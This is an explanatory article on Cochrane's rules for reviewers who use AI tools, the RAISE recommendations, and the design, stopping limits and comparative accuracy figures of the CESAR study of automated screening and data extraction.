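Cochrane conditionally allows its authors to use language models. It shares a position statement on AI with three other organisations that produce or support evidence reviews: the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Flemyng's *Right tool, right job* lists the statement's four expectations. Reviewers remain responsible for their work and must be able to show that AI does not compromise the work's rigour, report their use of AI fully, and keep it under human oversight.

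The details are in RAISE, short for Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis, a set of recommendations for developers and users of these tools. Its third document covers how reviewers should choose and use a tool. Cochrane points authors to the new version, released in March 2026, which sorts uses of AI into five categories:

- Reviewers may use the output directly, as long as they take its limitations into account.
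- A person must check the output before use, which usually means reading all of it.
- The team must test the tool within the review and find it good enough, for example as good as a person.
- The output may only provide ideas or supplement an established method.
- Reviewers should not use the output at all.

Flemyng writes that for all tools based on large language models, reviewers currently need either a human check or a test within the review. A test on someone else's trials is not enough by itself. Flemyng also lists reasons to reject a tool, including performance claims that rest only on the developer's own studies.

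The guidance is more cautious about using AI to judge bias than to extract facts. *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a summary of RAISE by the software company Nested Knowledge, states that reviewers should check extracted data and evaluate the tool in the context where they use it. For critical appraisal, which includes risk of bias, the summary warns of a "high risk of hallucination" and states that AI should only supplement human judgement and that the team should validate it within the review.

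RAISE also sets expectations for people who build and evaluate tools. According to a presentation for the US National Academies, evaluators of language models should develop prompts on one set of data, test them on another, and consider hallucinations and the stability of answers. Some earlier studies, including the one by Kartchner and colleagues, would not fully meet these expectations.

In its template, Cochrane asks reviewers who use a tool to name the tool's version and date of use, describe how people checked the output and state the tool's known limitations. The version matters because a check of Claude 2.1 is weak evidence of how a later Claude model will perform.

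### The CESAR study

Cochrane is also running its own test of AI tools, called CESAR. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, which is based on the platform trials that tested several COVID-19 treatments at once. All the tools share one protocol and one comparison group, in which people do the work. The researchers can drop a tool that performs badly and add a new one without restarting the study.

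The study will test tools for screening abstracts, screening full texts and extracting data, but not for assessing risk of bias, in about 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. Each tool will work both with human help and fully automatically. Gartlehner adds in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* that the team will allocate tools to reviews at random and run the fully automatic tasks ten times in one day to see how stable the answers are.

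Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions, and put five more on a reserve list. Cochrane stresses that the selection is not an endorsement. Gartlehner, one of the study's leaders, discloses an institutional conflict of interest, because RTI International, Gartlehner's employer, bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024. Gartlehner has no personal financial relationship with either company.

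The field has no agreed standard for how accurate a tool must be, so the researchers had to set their own limits. They drew partly on Flemyng's (2025) *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*, a survey of 92 people conducted in June and July 2025. The table compares the limits for data extraction with the performance of both methods in the six working reviews. Crossing either limit is enough to stop a tool.

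| Measure | Stop if the estimate is | Stop if the upper 95% limit is | Claude, then a human check | People only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Below 92% | Below 97% | 89.4% (88.6% to 90.1%) | 86.5% (85.7% to 87.3%) |
| Major errors | Above 3% | Above 2% | 2.5% (2.2% to 2.8%) | 2.7% (2.4% to 3.1%) |

Neither method would have met the limits, and people working alone would have fallen further short on sensitivity. Gartlehner's slides from April 2026 give slightly different limits, including 90% for sensitivity, but both methods would fail those too. The limits seem to reflect what reviewers hope for from AI more than what human extraction achieves. A tool could therefore be dropped from the study even if it is at least as accurate as the people it replaces.

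The limit for major errors is also hard to interpret. Flemyng explains that the researchers stop a tool if even the most optimistic estimate misses the target. That estimate is the upper end of the confidence interval for sensitivity but the lower end for major errors. The published rule uses the upper end for both. Taken literally, it could stop a tool that makes few major errors just because the team checked too few items to be sure of the error rate.

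CESAR's most useful result may be its measurement of how errors affect pooled estimates and ratings of the certainty of evidence. Gartlehner, in *What makes Cochrane’s new AI study innovative?*, describes it as the first study that aims to quantify these effects. Yun et al. and Pronesti et al. had already measured some effects of extraction errors, but CESAR could still add a good deal because neither team had people correct the errors first, as a working review would.

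Cochrane planned interim analyses for mid-2026 and results for later that year. Tahmasebi and colleagues wrote about the study in October, but no results appear to have been published by early December 2026.
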